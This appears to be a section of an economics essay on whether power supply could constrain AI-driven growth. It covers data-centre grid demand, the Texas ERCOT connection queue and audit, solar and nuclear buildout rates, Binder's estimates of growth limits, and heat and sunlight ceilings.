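The IEA reports strain at several of these steps. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and turbines are now scarce. Data centres also need more transformers and power electronics, some of which depend on materials from a few producers, notably China. Planning authorities are struggling with the number of applications.

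Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas plants next to their data centres. However, they must compete for the same turbines, and to be reliable, such a plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data centre uses. Work has begun on only about a fifth of these projects.

The IEA thinks on-site gas plants with a capacity of 15 to 27 gigawatts may power data centres by 2030. One gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), so these plants could supply at most 130 to 240 TWh a year, roughly a quarter to a half of the expected growth in data-centre demand.

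Data centres could also connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is busy. They could switch to batteries or postpone some computing for a few hours, so the grid would need fewer new lines and power stations.

### Texas in 2026

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the state's main grid. In June it was tracking requests from large users for more than 438 GW, nearly 89 percent of it for data centres, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). By August the total was about 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to a letter from Governor Greg Abbott quoted by Utility Dive.

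If all these projects ran constantly, they would use about 4,150 TWh a year. That is nearly as much electricity as the United States generated in 2025, and more than four times what the IEA expects the world's data centres to use in 2030. Most of the projects will therefore probably open late or not at all.

In June, state regulators approved a process called Batch Zero, in which ERCOT studies projects of 75 megawatts or more as a group. ERCOT planned to classify the applications in August, accept applications for the next batch in summer 2027, and publish a plan for new transmission lines in autumn 2027.

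On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of the projects, and ERCOT postponed the classification. The audit covers the projects' electricity and water use, tax incentives, ownership and effects on nearby communities. The pause doesn't apply to data centres already approved and under construction, those that generate their own power, or those outside ERCOT's grid, according to KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

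ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, said it would approve no large data centres until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. But the law firm Pillsbury notes that regulators allowed ERCOT to keep processing applications during Governor Abbott's audit.

By mid-September, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was preparing to survey more than 400 data centres and still expected to finish in December (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). At that point, Batch Zero included 191.8 GW of grid connection requests, about twice the grid's record demand, and more than 300 GW of requests fell outside it.

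A four-month audit is a short delay compared with the wait for new transmission lines, but new laws could have a longer effect. Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026) reports that the chairman of the state's utility commission expects the audit to shape legislation in the next session. One senior legislator wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centres. Repeal would make data centres more expensive to build in Texas, but developers could build elsewhere.

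### Electricity for a faster-growing economy

Electricity use doesn't have to rise as fast as output. US generation hardly changed between 2007 and 2021, although the economy and the population grew (Richter 2026, *Whoosh Goes Demand for Electricity*). Users had bought more efficient lights, appliances and industrial equipment and insulated their buildings. US generation rose 3 percent in 2025, to 4,528 TWh. World electricity demand also rose 3 percent that year (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*), about as fast as world output has recently grown.

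The next table starts from world demand of 32,000 TWh. The fourth column assumes that electricity use per unit of output falls by 2 percent a year, roughly what the flat US figures imply.

| Growth in output per year | Electricity after ten years, same use per unit of output | Extra electricity in the first year | Electricity after ten years, use per unit falling 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 43,000 TWh | 960 TWh | 35,000 TWh |
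| 10% | 83,000 TWh | 3,200 TWh | 68,000 TWh |
| 30% | 441,000 TWh | 9,600 TWh | 360,000 TWh |

Ordinary efficiency gains offset more than two-thirds of the extra electricity demand if output grows by 3 percent a year, but only a fifth if it grows by 30 percent. If output grew by 30 percent a year, electricity use per unit of output would have to fall by about 21 percent every year to keep growth in total use to 3 percent.

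A moderate acceleration in growth would be much easier to supply with electricity. With efficiency gains of 2 percent a year, output could grow by 5 percent while electricity use grew by only 3 percent, the same rate as in 2025. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4 percent, because the gains would come mostly in office-based services in rich countries. This estimate covers AI that makes existing work more productive. A fully automated economy would make far more steel and machinery, so it might need more electricity per unit of output than today's economy does.

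### How fast power supply can grow

China has the best record of expanding its power supply quickly. Its electricity generation roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, growing by about 12 percent a year, and it built long-distance lines to carry power to its coastal cities. For the world to match this, regions would have to build as fast on average as China did. That rate would supply enough electricity for output to grow by 10 percent a year, but no large country has expanded its electricity supply by 30 percent a year for a decade.

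China installed about 277 GW of solar panels in 2024. If the panels produce 15 percent of their maximum output on average, because of night and cloud, they supply about 360 TWh a year. Supplying the extra electricity for one year of 10 percent world growth would take about nine times as many panels, and 30 percent growth about 26 times as many.

Solar panel production can grow quickly. *Radical Energy Abundance*, an essay by an advocate of solar power, puts world production at about 450 GW in 2023 and its growth at 40 to 50 percent a year. If production kept growing by 40 percent a year, after about seven years new panels could supply all the extra electricity needed for 10 percent economic growth, but only about a tenth of that needed for 30 percent growth. These figures are optimistic because few industries keep growing by 40 percent a year for long, and solar power also needs storage and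 transmission lines.

Building solar factories ahead of demand would help electricity supply keep up with growth. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Casey Handmer says that China "might be accidentally correct" to invest in more solar production than it now needs. Nuclear plants produce power day and night, but they are large projects that take years to build, so they could support a long expansion better than a sudden one.

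### Oil depletion and an all-electric economy

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder finds that oil would run short much sooner than other fuels. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. He estimates that making today's buildings and equipment used about 500 billion barrels.

Doubling that stock with current methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, including what is used for transport and other purposes during construction. Expanding it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than remains. Natural gas would become scarce only when the economy reached eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

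A growing economy could replace these fuels with electricity from solar, wind or nuclear power. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. Total electricity demand would still rise by 42 percent, even without any growth in output. The table gives his maximum growth rates with full automation, using projected 2030 costs for the electric options. He assumes that factories run day and night and that nobody consumes anything.

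| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, no depletion | 79% | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 58% | 1.2 |
| Solar without storage | 68% | 1.0 |
| Wind | 65% | 1.1 |
| Nuclear | 50% | 1.4 |
| Solar with four hours of battery storage | 45% | 1.5 |

(These are continuously compounded rates, so 45 percent corresponds to output rising by 57 percent over a year.)

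Renewable power slows growth because it needs more equipment for each unit of electricity. At 2023 costs, solar with batteries gives a doubling time of 1.9 years, which is why Binder writes that an all-electric economy would double in closer to two years than one. The calculation assumes four hours of storage, which would not last a night, and omits extra transmission lines and backup plants. But a real grid would combine several sources and need less storage than a solar-only grid.

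None of the figures in the table allow for construction delays or consumption. Applying Binder's usual assumptions about both to solar with batteries at 2030 costs reduces growth to about 22 percent a year. This rough calculation suggests that choosing clean energy could by itself keep a fully automated economy below the threshold for explosive growth. Growth would still be about seven times the world's recent rate.

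More advanced technology might remove much of this slowdown. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If the payback time is *T*, energy supply cannot grow faster than 1/*T*, even if all the energy produced goes into building more power sources.

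Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder estimates that a system of thin panels designed to last only one year could do this in about ten days, even counting the energy used to make its storage and long transmission lines. After accounting for the factories, he estimates that energy supply could double every ten days to a month. His design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale and on engineering estimates developed with Claude, so his results are weak evidence about the first decade after full automation.

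### Delays and lasting limits

Growth can be fast even if power stations take a long time to build. If a station takes five years to build and companies start 20 percent more stations each year, they will also finish 20 percent more each year once the first ones open. The construction time mainly delays the start of growth by five years. Long delays also lower the growth rate when new stations depend on energy from earlier ones, but in Binder's calculations it stays far above trend.

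A fixed limit on construction would have a more lasting effect. Suppose that permits or a shortage of equipment limited the world to adding 1,500 TWh of annual supply each year. Supply would grow 4.7 percent in the first year, but only about 3.2 percent a year after ten years and 2.4 percent after twenty. If efficiency improved by 2 percent a year, output could still grow about 4.5 percent a year after twenty years.

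If efficiency improved by about 2 percent a year, electricity supply would have to grow by only about 1 percent a year to hold world output growth at 3 percent. That is a third of its 2025 rate, and AI would be making new power stations more valuable. Without efficiency gains, supply growth would have to stay at about 3 percent for decades. Lasting restrictions in most large economies could keep supply growth this low, but the Texas pause is much too short and has too many exemptions to show that such restrictions are likely.

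A delay of several years is much easier to defend. Even in the planned transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes 4.3 to 6.7 years to double. Real companies would probably take longer, particularly if they waited for demand to rise before ordering turbines and transformers.

### Sunlight and waste heat

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who expect physical limits to stop explosive growth rarely calculate how much growth those limits allow. Sunlight could supply at most about 1,000 times present energy use, and that figure assumes solar panels cover the whole planet, including the oceans.

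Waste heat could become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, now about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. If people used 100 times as much energy from nuclear or fossil fuels, this would rise to about 4 watts, which would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar power would add less heat because the ground already absorbs much of the sunlight that panels would collect.

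The lower number in each range below applies if energy use per unit of output stays constant, and the higher one applies if it falls by 2 percent a year.

| Growth in output per year | Years until energy use is 100 times today's | Years until energy use is 1,000 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 156 to 490 | 234 to 740 |
| 10% | 48 to 61 | 72 to 92 |
| 30% | 18 to 19 | 26 to 29 |

Growth of 30 percent a year could not continue on Earth for much more than 25 years unless energy use per unit of output fell much faster than it has in the past. The economy would be at least 1,000 times its present size by the time it reached the limit set by sunlight.
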